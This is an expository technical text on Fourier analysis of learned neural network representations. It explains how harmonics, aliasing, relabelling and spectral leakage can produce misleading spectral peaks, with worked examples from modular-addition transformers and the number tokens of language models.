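# Signal processing artifacts in Fourier analyses of learned neural representations

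## What it means to find a frequency in a neural network

Fourier analysis of learned representations is used to study how neural networks handle numbers. A network represents each input as a vector, a list of values learned during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the computations inside trained networks, arrange the vectors for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in order and apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence of values as a sum of waves. When a few waves are much stronger than the rest, researchers often conclude that the network represents numbers by those waves, and sometimes that it calculates with them. The technique has produced some of the most detailed accounts of a computation inside a neural network. It can also mislead, because some features of a computed spectrum are artifacts, which come from the analysis and match no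 periodic pattern in the network.

### The table and the transform

Every analysis of this kind starts from a table in which each row holds the network's vector for one input number and each column holds one dimension of that vector. For the small network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, the table has 113 rows and 128 columns. The Fourier transform treats the values in a column like a sound recording, with the row number in place of time. The analyst, not the network, supplies this order. It is usually counting order, and a different order can give a very different spectrum, as Nguyen (2026) showed in *The Discrete-Log Clock* for a network that multiplies.

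Take a single column with N values, x(0) to x(N − 1). The discrete Fourier transform, or DFT, computes one coefficient for each whole number k from 0 to N − 1:

X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N), with the sum running over n = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

The factor e^(−2πikn/N) equals cos(2πkn/N) − i·sin(2πkn/N). The real part of X(k) measures how closely the column matches a cosine that completes k cycles over the table, and the imaginary part does the same, with the sign reversed, for a sine. Each k is a bin, and the wave in bin k has a period of N/k rows. The magnitude |X(k)| is the strength of the wave, the squared magnitude is its power, and the angle of X(k) is its phase, the point in its cycle where the wave starts. Bin 0 holds only the column's average. Because the columns contain real numbers, bins k and N − k have the same magnitude, so plots for 113 inputs stop at bin 56.

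A table with eight rows is small enough to work by hand. Here it is on its side, with two columns that each repeat every four rows:

| Row n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column A | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Column B | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Only rows 0, 2, 4 and 6 contribute to the transform of column A. In bin 2 the wave factors at those rows are 1, −1, 1 and −1, which match the data, so X(2) = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. In bin 1 the factors are 1, −i, −1 and i, so the terms cancel and X(1) = 1 + i − 1 − i = 0. Every other bin is also zero except bin 6, the mirror image of bin 2. Column A is therefore a single wave with power 16 and period 8/2 = 4. Column B gives X(2) = −4i, which has the same magnitude but a phase that differs by a quarter of a cycle.

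A real table has hundreds or thousands of columns, so analysts usually summarize it by adding up the power in bin k over all columns, or by taking the square root of that total, which is the norm of the frequency's coefficients. In the example, the total for bin 2 is 32 and the norm is about 5.7. Read as points in a plane, the rows of the two columns are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1), and then the same four again. They go round a circle twice, and this is what researchers mean when they say that a network places numbers on a circle.

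The norm alone can't be used to distinguish a circle from a line, because it discards the phases. If column B were a copy of column A, the total power in bin 2 would still be 32, but the points would move back and forth along a straight line, with rows 1 and 3 in the same spot.

A column with a 1 in row 0 and zeros everywhere else has X(k) = 1 for every k, so its spectrum is flat. The DFT rewrites any column exactly as a sum of waves, even one where nothing repeats within the table, so a nonzero coefficient is not evidence of a cycle. People look for a peak, a bin well above the others, but even a peak can have causes other than a wave of that period.

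### Modular addition and grokking

The best-known use of the method is on modular addition, the task of computing (a + b) mod p, where sums start again from 0 after p − 1. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces the task with a clock, on which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock because 14 wraps around to 2. With p = 113, 100 + 20 gives 7 and 112 + 1 gives 0, so the last row of the table is a genuine neighbour of the first.

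There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the design behind most language models, on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but still did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022.

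A slower change underlies the jump. Nanda and colleagues divide the training run into a phase of memorization, up to about pass 1,400, a long phase in which a periodic mechanism grows while test performance barely changes, and a final clean-up from about pass 9,400. In the clean-up, weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks the network's weights, removes what remains of the memorized answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a similar, widely cited explanation in which a memorizing and a generalizing solution coexist and weight decay favours the more efficient one. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measure the hidden change in a simpler network at p = 31. While the training loss varied by less than 8%, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%, and the share of hidden activity that depends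 only on a + b, their measure of Fourier structure, rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

### Five frequencies and the algorithm behind them

Nanda and colleagues applied the DFT down the 113 rows of the trained embedding table and took the norm across its 128 columns. Only six of the 56 distinct frequencies had a non-negligible norm. Five of these, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, also appear in later parts of the network and are called the key frequencies. Their periods are not whole numbers (113/14 is about 8.07), but each wave completes a whole number of cycles over the 113 rows, so it continues without a break from the last row back to the first.

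Why would waves help with addition? Choose one key frequency and write w for 2πk/p. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which amounts to setting a and b as angles on a dial. The attention and neuron layers then multiply these values and combine the products according to two school identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

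The two angles have now become one, the angle for a + b. No separate step is necessary for the wrap-around, because increasing a + b by p turns the dial through k full circles and leaves it where it was. For each candidate answer c, the output weights then form

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc).

Here cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants stored in the weights, so this step is a plain weighted sum. Finally the network adds the results for all key frequencies. The logit for c, meaning the score that the network gives to that answer, is a weighted sum over k of

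cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals (a + b) mod p, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

A single frequency would be enough in principle, since for prime p each cosine has only one true maximum, but some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a complete turn. At k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961) but below zero at k = 52. With equal weights, the five cosines add up to 5 for the right answer and only about 1.4 for the answer that is off by 8.

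Evidence beyond the embedding spectrum supports this algorithm. Nanda and colleagues found that a formula in a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, and that a sum of the five cosine terms explains 95% of the variance in the logits. They also removed frequencies from the running network and measured its performance. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, each had three or four key frequencies, and these mostly differed between networks. One had 40, 44 and 53, and another had 17, 32, 42 and 51.

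Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, returned to the public copy of the original network, which solves all 12,769 pairs. For each key frequency they computed two vectors of 128 values, one collecting the cosine coefficients of all the columns and one the sine coefficients:

C = (2/p) Σ e(a)·cos(wa) and S = (2/p) Σ e(a)·sin(wa),

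where e(a) is the embedding of a and the sum runs over all 113 numbers. The part of e(a) that belongs to this frequency is then exactly C·cos(wa) + S·sin(wa). If C and S pointed along the same line, the numbers would run back and forth as in the copied-column example. At all five key frequencies they do not, so the numbers trace a closed loop in a plane. (The loop is a true circle only if C and S are also perpendicular and equally long; otherwise it is an ellipse.)

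The main result from Fuentes and colleagues limits how literally one should take the algorithm. Ideal addition of angles corresponds to multiplying complex numbers, which keeps very small circles round. When they made small, continuous changes to the inputs, they found that the network's version stretches such circles into ellipses, typically 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as they are wide. The trigonometric formula describes very well what the network does with the 113 numbers it was built for, but is less accurate between them.

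### How training arrives at these frequencies

Sines and cosines can solve modular addition, and Edelman and colleagues gave an early explanation of why training finds them, for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Training with weak regularization tends towards the solution with the largest margin, the one that separates right from wrong answers most clearly for a given total size of weights. They proved that if such a network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons and reaches the maximum margin, each neuron's weights are pure waves of a single frequency. They also proved that the neurons together use every frequency, so a short list of key frequencies is a property of certain trained networks and not a requirement of modular addition.

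That theorem describes the end point of training, and work from 2026 describes how networks get there. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues tracked the DFT of each neuron's weights throughout training. A neuron starts with random weights, so all frequencies are present at low strength. Each frequency grows at a rate that depends on its current strength and on how well the phases of the neuron's input and output weights match. If one starts slightly stronger and better aligned, its lead grows exponentially until it dominates the neuron, which the researchers compare to a winning lottery ticket. In their experiment at p = 23, with 512 neurons, each neuron settled on one frequency, and all 11 possible frequencies were represented. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues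 proved a general form of the result for networks with squaring neurons trained on the complete table of sums. They showed that each neuron converges to a single frequency with probability one, and that every frequency is equally likely to be the one it converges to under uniform random initialization.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that such an analysis assumes from the outset that Fourier waves are the right way to describe the weights. They start from the training data instead. Adding a fixed a moves every b the same number of places round the circle, and sines and cosines are the patterns that change only in phase under such a shift. Because of this regularity, the training equations split approximately into a separate system for each frequency. Weight decay then acts as a threshold, so a neuron in which no frequency grows fast enough shrinks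 towards zero.

Whether a neuron learns a single clean frequency depends on the type of neuron and on its starting point. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, studied a lone ReLU neuron, the common type that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. From a range of starting points with positive probability, the neuron goes permanently silent early in training, and its weights freeze in the shape of an isolated spike. The power is then divided equally among the frequencies, as with the lone 1 in the eight-row table, so each holds a fraction 2/(p − 1) of it, which is under 2% at p = 113. This does not contradict the proof by He and colleagues, because squaring neurons have no silent region. The training procedure matters too. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that a network trained at p = 31 with a modified learning rule relied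 on its leading frequencies, as an ordinary network does, but spread that reliance over more of them.

### Number tokens in language models

The second setting, a language model, is messier. Language models read text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters, and many have a separate token for each whole number up to several hundred (520 in GPT-2-XL, 361 in GPT-J and 999 in Llama 3.1). An analyst can stack the vectors for these tokens into a table and proceed as before. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) did so and found large components with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of many models. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same peaks in every pretrained model they examined, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3.

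A wave of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and a wave of period 10 follows the last digit. Zhou and colleagues report that in a version of GPT-2-XL they trained further on addition problems, slow waves give the rough size of the answer and fast ones determine properties such as whether it is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the number vectors of three mid-sized models as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They argue that the models add by turning these circles, much as the modular network does.

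The table no longer wraps around, because 999 + 1 is 1000 rather than 0, but the DFT still treats it as one period of a repeating signal. The number of rows now depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, or on the analyst's choice. For GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark left out the last number and used 360 rows because 360 has more divisors than 361. If a wave's period does not divide the number of rows, its power spreads over many frequency bins, which engineers call leakage.

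The summaries also differ. Nanda and colleagues take the norm across columns. Kantamneni and Tegmark subtract the mean and then average the magnitudes, while Fu and colleagues sum the power and divide by the median over all frequencies. In a table with 100 columns, a wave of magnitude 4 in one column has the same norm as a wave of magnitude 0.4 in all 100, but its average magnitude is ten times smaller. Two spectra from the same network can therefore rank the same frequencies differently.

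### Presence, origin and use

Readers of a spectrum often use one tall peak to answer three questions: whether the representation contains a pattern of that period, what put it there, and whether the network uses it to produce its answers. These questions of presence, origin and use need different evidence.

Whether a frequency is present depends only on the table of vectors. A peak in the spectrum is an artifact in the strict sense when no matching pattern repeats in the vectors, so the frequency is not present. For instance, a column that drifts steadily upward gives a peak in bin 1, although it never returns to its starting value.

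A pattern can be real and still be weak evidence of what a network has learned. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a body of training text and applied the DFT to the counts. The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 already appeared, with no network involved. In modular addition the waves have a different origin, since the task favours waves in general and the random starting point influences which ones prevail. Wang and colleagues likewise separate the question of which circuit a network implements from why training produced it.

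A network can contain a frequency without making significant use of it. In the network at p = 113, the embedding has six strong frequencies, but later layers make significant use of only five. The sixth is not an artifact and presumably arose in much the same way as the others, but anyone inferring the algorithm from the peaks in the embedding would have wrongly included it. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested use more directly by replacing a model's internal vector for a number with the vector that their fitted helix predicts, then checking whether the model's answer changed accordingly.

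Fu and colleagues provide the evidence against relying on peaks alone. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of language model, on the same text. The LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's. But a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the vectors, could recover n mod 10 well only from the transformer. It did no better than chance on the LSTM, where other variation between the vectors obscured the periodic part. Fu and colleagues conclude that a spectrum is not enough to show modular structure, and they name Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred such structure from a spectrum. The criticism holds for spectra in general but seems unfair to Nanda and colleagues, who followed the spectrum with tests of the running network. Few later analyses have a network small enough to check as completely.

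The remaining chapters cover the three questions in order, starting with whether a frequency is present. The range, trend, window and ordering of the data can all create or hide a peak.

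## Complete cycles: exact frequencies, harmonics and aliases

Spectra are easiest to interpret in modular addition, because the inputs 0 to p − 1 form one complete cycle and the DFT of a complete cycle is exact. The remaining difficulties are that whole numbers sample a wave only at intervals and that the network's nonlinear steps change the shape of its waves.

### Why nothing leaks

Suppose a column contains a pure wave that completes m cycles over the p rows, e^(2πimn/p). Its coefficient in bin k is

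Σ e^(2πi(m − k)n/p), with the sum running over n = 0, 1, …, p − 1.

For k = m, every term equals 1 and the sum is p. For any other bin, the terms are points spaced evenly around a circle and sum to zero, so all the power stays in bin m.

At p = 113, the transform uses a constant term plus a cosine and a sine at each of 56 frequencies, for a total of 113 components, the same as the number of values. Every function of n mod 113 can therefore be written as a weighted sum of these components in exactly one way. That sum may need every frequency, as the flat spectrum of a single spike showed, so if a network's spectrum has only a few peaks, this is a property of the network and not of the transform.

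The argument also applies to quantities that depend on both inputs, if the analyst transforms along a and then along b. Nanda and colleagues did this for the logits over all 12,769 pairs and found only twenty components of significant size. These were four products of sines and cosines for each of the five key frequencies.

Engineers often limit leakage by multiplying data by a window, a set of weights that falls to zero at both ends. There is no leakage here, so a window would only distort the spectrum. The common Hann window, with weights 0.5 − 0.5·cos(2πn/p), halves the height of each wave and adds a copy at a quarter of the original height to each neighbouring bin. In the network at p = 113, it would mix the key frequencies 41 and 42.

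All of this requires exactly p rows. Many of these networks have one more token, for the equals sign. The transformers trained for *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), for example, use p = 59 and have 60 tokens. An analyst who left the extra row in the table would lose the exact fit.

### Mirror copies and relabelled numbers

A wave that someone measures only at whole numbers can coincide with a wave of another frequency, which engineers call an alias. This is why bins k and p − k mirror each other. For whole n,

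cos(2π(p − k)n/p) = cos(2πn − 2πkn/p) = cos(2πkn/p),

and the sine only changes sign. At p = 113, frequencies 54 and 59 are the same wave. To find the bin for any larger frequency, take its remainder after division by p and, if the result is above p/2, subtract it from p.

Papers differ in how they handle these copies. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, studied a network that reads its inputs one at a time, again at p = 113, and found the same six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) in its embedding, hidden states and output weights. Rangamani calls values of k above 56 "harmonics" of the lower ones, but they are mirror copies. The copy of 54, at 59, adds no new information, whereas the second harmonic of 54, at 108, folds back to 5 and is a different wave. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, list the frequencies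 17, 3 and 44 for a network at p = 59, where 44 is 15 in the convention used here.

The frequencies also depend on the order of the rows. Suppose an analyst lists the numbers in steps of 35, wrapping at 113: 0, 35, 70, 105, 27, 62 and so on. A wave of frequency 42 then completes a single cycle over the table, because 42 × 35 = 1470 = 13 × 113 + 1. In general, if row t holds the number ut mod p, frequency k moves to uk mod p. With u = 35, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 become 38, 18, 34, 1 and 12, with the same heights.

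This change preserves modular addition, since ua + ub = u(a + b). Nothing in the task makes 14 a low frequency, 52 a high one, or 41 and 42 close together. Accordingly, Yip and colleagues found that the key frequencies of 151 networks differing only in random seed were spread roughly evenly over all possible values. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) choose u separately for each neuron so that relabelling makes its main frequency 1. At p = 59, neurons from three different architectures then trace the same kind of smooth, single-cycle curve.

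The freedom is smaller when the modulus is not prime. With modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, and no one-to-one relabelling can turn it into a wave that takes 66 steps. McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained at 66 favoured frequencies that divide the modulus. In language models there is no such freedom at all, because a slow wave over ordinary numbers does tell small from large. (Networks that multiply need another kind of reordering, which a later chapter explains.)

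Relabelling changes which frequencies are neighbours, but it preserves multiples. If one frequency is twice another, it stays twice the other under every u, up to folding.

### Harmonics from a ReLU

Multiples matter because a ReLU creates them. It cuts off the negative half of a wave, and the result is no longer a pure cosine:

ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + (1/2)·cos θ + (2/3π)·cos 2θ − (2/15π)·cos 4θ + (2/35π)·cos 6θ − …

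Neuron 0, one of the neurons that Nanda and colleagues plotted, has a main frequency of 42. An idealized neuron that applies a ReLU to a pure wave of this frequency has the following spectrum at p = 113.

| Multiple | Frequency before folding | Bin in the plot | Amplitude relative to the main wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | 84 | 29 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 168 | 55 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 252 | 26 | 0.04 |

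Because of folding, the peaks in bins 26, 29, 42 and 55 look unrelated, and someone might count them as four features instead of one. If the neuron also has a bias, so that it cuts the wave above or below the middle, odd multiples of the frequency appear too, starting with 3 × 42 = 126, which folds to 13.

The neuron's output does contain a component that repeats 29 times over the table, so these harmonics are not artifacts in the strict sense. But it would be a mistake to count that component as a separately learned frequency.

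Relabelling by 35 puts the four peaks at 1, 2, 4 and 6, with heights that fall in the expected proportions, which is good evidence for a harmonic series. One frequency being a multiple of another is not good evidence by itself, because 113 is prime and the multiples of 42 eventually reach every bin. Even small multiples turn up by chance. Five frequencies drawn at random from 56 contain, on average, about 0.7 cases in which one is double or triple another. The network at p = 113 has such a case, since 3 × 14 = 42, but 42 is a frequency in its own right because it is already strong in the embedding, before any ReLU, and dominates neurons of its own.

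The most direct check is to compare a neuron's spectrum before and after its ReLU. Power that appears only afterwards comes from the ReLU, and it vanishes if one removes the main wave from the input and recomputes the output. Phases provide another check. If the main wave shifts by an angle φ, its second harmonic shifts by 2φ (with the sign reversed if the harmonic has folded), so the two phases lie on a line across many neurons. The phases of separately learned frequencies need not follow this relation.

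A fixed phase relation does not prove that a ReLU produced the harmonic. Yip and colleagues examined the inputs to the ReLUs in their 151 networks and found that in about 84% of neurons, the second-largest component already had twice the main frequency. For example, a neuron tuned to 22 at p = 59 has its second component at 44, which folds to 15. In most of the well-behaved networks, the phase of this component was close to 2φ + π. These components are small, since the largest frequency explains over 90% of the variance for most neurons, but they are in the weights. McCracken and colleagues also found secondary frequencies before the ReLU, which were rarer in wider networks.

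Training can put harmonics into the weights because the learning signal also passes through the ReLU. He et al. started each neuron with a single frequency k, using p = 23. After training, the input weights also had small components at 3k and 5k, and the output weights at 2k and 3k. They call this "leakage", but it is unrelated to spectral leakage, which occurs when a wave doesn't complete a whole number of cycles across the table. In their theory, the push towards the r-th multiple falls as 1/r², and the output weights receive only odd multiples. The 2k component they observed contradicts the second prediction, so the predicted rate of decline seems more reliable than the predicted list of multiples.

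Summing power over all neurons can make the source of a peak even harder to identify. The main network in the study by Yip and colleagues has the key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Frequency 36 appears both in neurons with main frequency 18, as 2 × 18, and in neurons with main frequency 12, as 3 × 12. In a total spectrum these contributions form one peak, at bin 23 after folding, and separating them requires the spectra of individual neurons.

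### Half frequencies and the pizza algorithm

The explanation for why a network would keep a component at twice its main frequency involves an algorithm usually written with half frequencies, which the DFT never shows.

The algorithm in the previous chapter multiplies sines and cosines of a and b. Zhong and colleagues call it the "clock" and found an alternative, the "pizza", in transformers whose attention weights are constant. Such a network can only add the two embeddings before its ReLU layer. With w = 2πk/p, the average of two cosines is

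½·[cos(wa) + cos(wb)] = cos(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b)/2).

The sines give the same expression with sin(w(a + b)/2) as the last factor. Geometrically, the network takes the midpoint between two points on a circle. The direction of the midpoint depends on a + b, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.

With k = 17 and p = 59, cos(wa) completes 17 full cycles when a increases by 59, so it returns to the same value. Each factor on the right completes 8.5 cycles and changes sign. The two sign changes cancel, so the product is a proper function of a mod 59 even though neither factor is. Transforming one factor alone over 59 values would spread its power out from bins 8 and 9, because 8.5 cycles falls between them. The transform of the sum has power only at frequency 17, once for a and once for b.

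The frequency of 8.5 comes from the formula the analyst chose, not from the network. Frequency 17 has the mirror copy 42, so the same sum can be factored equally well using half of 42, which is 21. Both factors are then periodic, and the vectors are unchanged. Real half-frequency waves seem to occur, but rarely. McCracken and colleagues report a few neurons in very wide networks that fit a wave at half a whole-number frequency, which earlier theories had excluded.

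To get from the midpoint to the answer, the network has to double the angle w(a + b)/2. Zhong and colleagues point out that absolute values can do this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Yip and colleagues worked out how the ReLU neurons do it together. A neuron with phase φ responds to the midpoint with ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)), multiplied by the distance from the centre, and contributes to each candidate answer c with weight cos(wc + 2φ). When the phases are spread evenly round the circle, everything cancels except the part that comes from the second harmonic:

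∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ))·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(w(a + b − c)).

The answer comes from the harmonic that looked like a by-product of the ReLU. The sum over the trained network's neurons differs from the integral by only 3% to 5%.

The resulting logit is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c)). When a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the first factor is close to zero, so the logits for different answers are nearly equal. The small component at twice the main frequency compensates by adding a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b))·cos(w(a + b − c)), which favours the right answer for exactly those pairs.

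The compensation is large enough to change which formula fits better. For the complete logits of their main network, Yip and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.98 with the clock formula and 0.86 with the pizza formula. When they kept only the contribution from the absolute-value part of the ReLU, the clock formula's R² fell to 0.85 and the pizza formula's rose to 0.99.

Zhong and colleagues had already noticed extra circles at double the frequency in the embedding, but judged them unimportant for the final predictions. The three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and the three extra ones alone gave 16.7%. Both findings can be right, because a component can change the margin between the top answer and the others without often changing which answer is on top. The embedding's spectrum still has six peaks, though the computation relies mainly on three of them.

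The frequencies alone also can't distinguish the clock from the pizza, because both start from the same circles. Even a good fit to the logits is weak evidence, since the clock formula explains 81% of the variance of pure pizza logits. This follows from the averages of |cos x| and its square, which are 2/π and 1/2, and give (2/π)²/(1/2) = 8/π². *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports the same figure from synthetic data, both for the clock formula fitted to pizza logits and for the reverse. A better test measures how much the correct logit varies when a − b is fixed, relative to its total variation. Zhong and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.17 for a typical pizza network and 0.85 for a typical clock.

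### One lookup, five peaks

Any repeating pattern that isn't a pure sine wave has harmonics, so they can appear without a ReLU. A table of units digits is an extreme case.

Imagine that a network represents the numbers 0 to 999 with ten dimensions, one for each units digit. The column for digit 3 contains a 1 in rows 3, 13, 23 and so on, and zeros elsewhere. The table holds exactly 100 repeats, so the DFT is exact again. The column for digit d equals

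1/10 + (1/5)·[cos(2πm/10) + cos(4πm/10) + cos(6πm/10) + cos(8πm/10)] + (1/10)·cos(πm), where m = n − d.

The four waves in the bracket have periods T = 10, 5, 3.33 and 2.5 and equal amplitude. The last wave has period 2 and half that amplitude. A plot of |X(k)| up to the middle bin still shows five peaks of the same height, because each of the other waves splits its amplitude between a bin and its mirror copy, while the T = 2 bin is its own mirror. If one adds the power of the mirror bins, T = 2 has half as much as each of the others. Other digits only shift the phases, so totals over all ten columns show the same pattern.

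This network has no dimension for odd and even and none for remainders after division by 5, yet its spectrum has peaks at T = 2 and T = 5. Different codes give different sets of peaks:

| What the vectors store | Periods with a peak |
|---|---|
| Units digit, one dimension per digit | 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5, 2 |
| Odd or even only | 2 |
| n mod 5, one dimension per remainder | 5, 2.5 |
| Odd or even, plus n mod 5, in separate dimensions | 5, 2.5, 2 |
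| A circle of period 10 | 10 |

Separate codes for parity and n mod 5 together identify the units digit, but they produce no Fourier components at T = 10 or 3.33. Components at those periods require a code that depends jointly on parity and n mod 5.

In the language model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on addition, the strongest fast components in the outputs of the last 15 layers have periods of around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, but not 3.33. The range of numbers cannot explain this absence, because the transform covers 520 numbers, so T = 3.33 falls exactly on bin 156 and T = 10 on bin 52. A plain lookup with equal strengths would have produced equally tall peaks at both periods.

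The missing peak counts against a plain lookup, but it doesn't show that the model has separate features for parity and n mod 5. Zhou and colleagues marked only the ten largest components, so a weaker one at period 3.33 may exist. More importantly, the lookup produces equal peaks because its vectors for the ten digits are equally far apart. If some digits have more similar vectors than others, the heights change, and a single code for the units digit can produce any combination of strengths at the five periods.

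A linear probe would not settle the question either, because it could recover parity perfectly from the plain lookup by adding up the dimensions for the odd digits. An intervention could do better. If the T = 2 component is reversed in the vector for a number that ends in 3, the plain lookup's dimension for 3 falls from 1 to 0.8 and no other rises above 0.2, so a model that picks the largest still outputs 3. A model that reads parity and n mod 5 separately would output 8.

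## Ranges that cut a cycle short: leakage and missing peaks

In a table that does not wrap around, such as one of a language model's number tokens, a wave can end partway through its period. The DFT has no bin for such a wave, so it represents the wave as a mixture of all the frequencies it does have bins for. The largest component has a lower amplitude than the original wave and a slightly different period. In one published case, a peak disappeared when the researchers added a single number to the table.

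### A wave between two bins

Suppose a column holds a wave of period T. Over N rows it completes f = N/T cycles, and f need not be a whole number. Bin k receives

X(k) = Σ e^(2πi(f − k)n/N), with the sum running over n = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

Each term is the previous one multiplied by a constant, so this is a geometric series with the sum

X(k) = (1 − e^(2πi(f − k))) / (1 − e^(2πi(f − k)/N)).

Because |1 − e^(iθ)| = 2·|sin(θ/2)|, the magnitude is

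|X(k)| = |sin(π(f − k)) / sin(π(f − k)/N)|.

Mathematicians call this function the Dirichlet kernel. If f is a whole number, the ratio is zero in every bin except k = f, where it reaches its limit of N. This is the exact case from the previous chapter. If f is not a whole number, the numerator is never zero, so every bin receives part of the wave.

Let δ be the distance from f to the nearest bin, which is at most 0.5. Dividing the magnitude by N gives the fraction of the amplitude that remains in that bin. For tables with hundreds of rows, this fraction is almost exactly sin(πδ)/(πδ).

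| Offset δ | Amplitude in the nearest bin | Power in the nearest bin | Amplitude in the next-nearest bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 97% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 88% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.4 | 76% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 41% | 64% |

Further out, the amplitude falls only in proportion to distance. A wave exactly halfway between two bins puts 64% of its amplitude in each of them, 21% in each of the next pair and 13% in each of the pair after that. (It is the squares of these fractions that add up to 1.)

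*Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (Tian, Jin et al., 2026) derives the same formula for models that read a long series of measurements in short pieces. It compares the loss of height to looking at a landscape through a picket fence. The DFT shows the full curve only at certain frequencies, and the top of the curve may fall between them.

*Gravity Gradient Noise from Asteroids* (Fedderke, Graham and Rajendran, 2021) attributes leakage to a mismatch between the ends of the data. The DFT joins the last row to the first, so a wave that stops partway through a cycle has a jump where the two meet, and a jump contains every frequency.

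Leakage can also hide other waves. Fedderke and colleagues added three cosines of very different strengths, ten bins apart. When each completed a whole number of cycles, all three appeared in the spectrum. When they moved all three by the same fraction of a bin, leakage from the strongest largely hid the other two, and the strongest peak itself shifted. Ten bins away from a wave with an offset of 0.5, the leaked amplitude is still about 3%, which is enough to cover a wave thirty times weaker. (A window brings such weak waves back, at a cost that a later chapter describes.)

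### Why 361 numbers hid what 360 showed

In the clearest published case, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on consecutive whole numbers starting from 0 and applied the DFT to the model's internal vectors after its first layer. The spectrum had a prominent peak at T = 2 when they used 360 numbers, but not when they used 361. They had chosen 360 for its divisors, of which it has 24, while 361 is 19² and has only three. They report the comparison in an appendix, call the sensitivity to sample size a limitation, and describe the Fourier analysis as preliminary.

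Over 361 rows, waves of period 10, 5 and 2 complete 36.1, 72.2 and 180.5 cycles, and their spectral peaks keep 98%, 94% and 64% of their amplitude. Parity, the period-2 wave, loses the most because it is half a cycle from a whole number, the largest offset possible.

The loss is visible in the last bin of the plot, 180, whose waves have a period of 361/180, or about 2.006. The bin's sine alternates in sign between odd and even numbers, as it should, but its size at n is sin(πn/361), which grows from zero at the start of the range to one in the middle and then shrinks back. Its average size is 2/π, or about 0.64. The bin's cosine contributes almost nothing, because it matches the parity pattern in the first half of the range and opposes it in the second. The alternation breaks where the table wraps around, because the even number 360 is followed by the even number 0.

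A loss of 36% may not be enough to explain why the peak disappeared. A peak three times as high as its surroundings would still be nearly twice as high. Other effects could add to it, though Kantamneni and Tegmark do not test them:

- They average magnitudes over thousands of columns. In a column where parity is weak compared with the other variation, the wave raises the average magnitude roughly in proportion to its power, and the power falls by 59%.
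- The peak is at the very edge of the plot. With 360 rows it is a single spike, but with 361 it becomes a slope, with 21% of the amplitude in bin 179 and 13% in bin 178.
- Software that labels peaks by exact period would find no bin with T = 2.

The 36% figure also depends on parity being equally strong throughout the range. If the parity signal were present only for numbers below 100, bin 180 would keep 97% of the signal's amplitude. If the signal were strong at both ends of the range and weak in the middle, the loss would exceed 36%.

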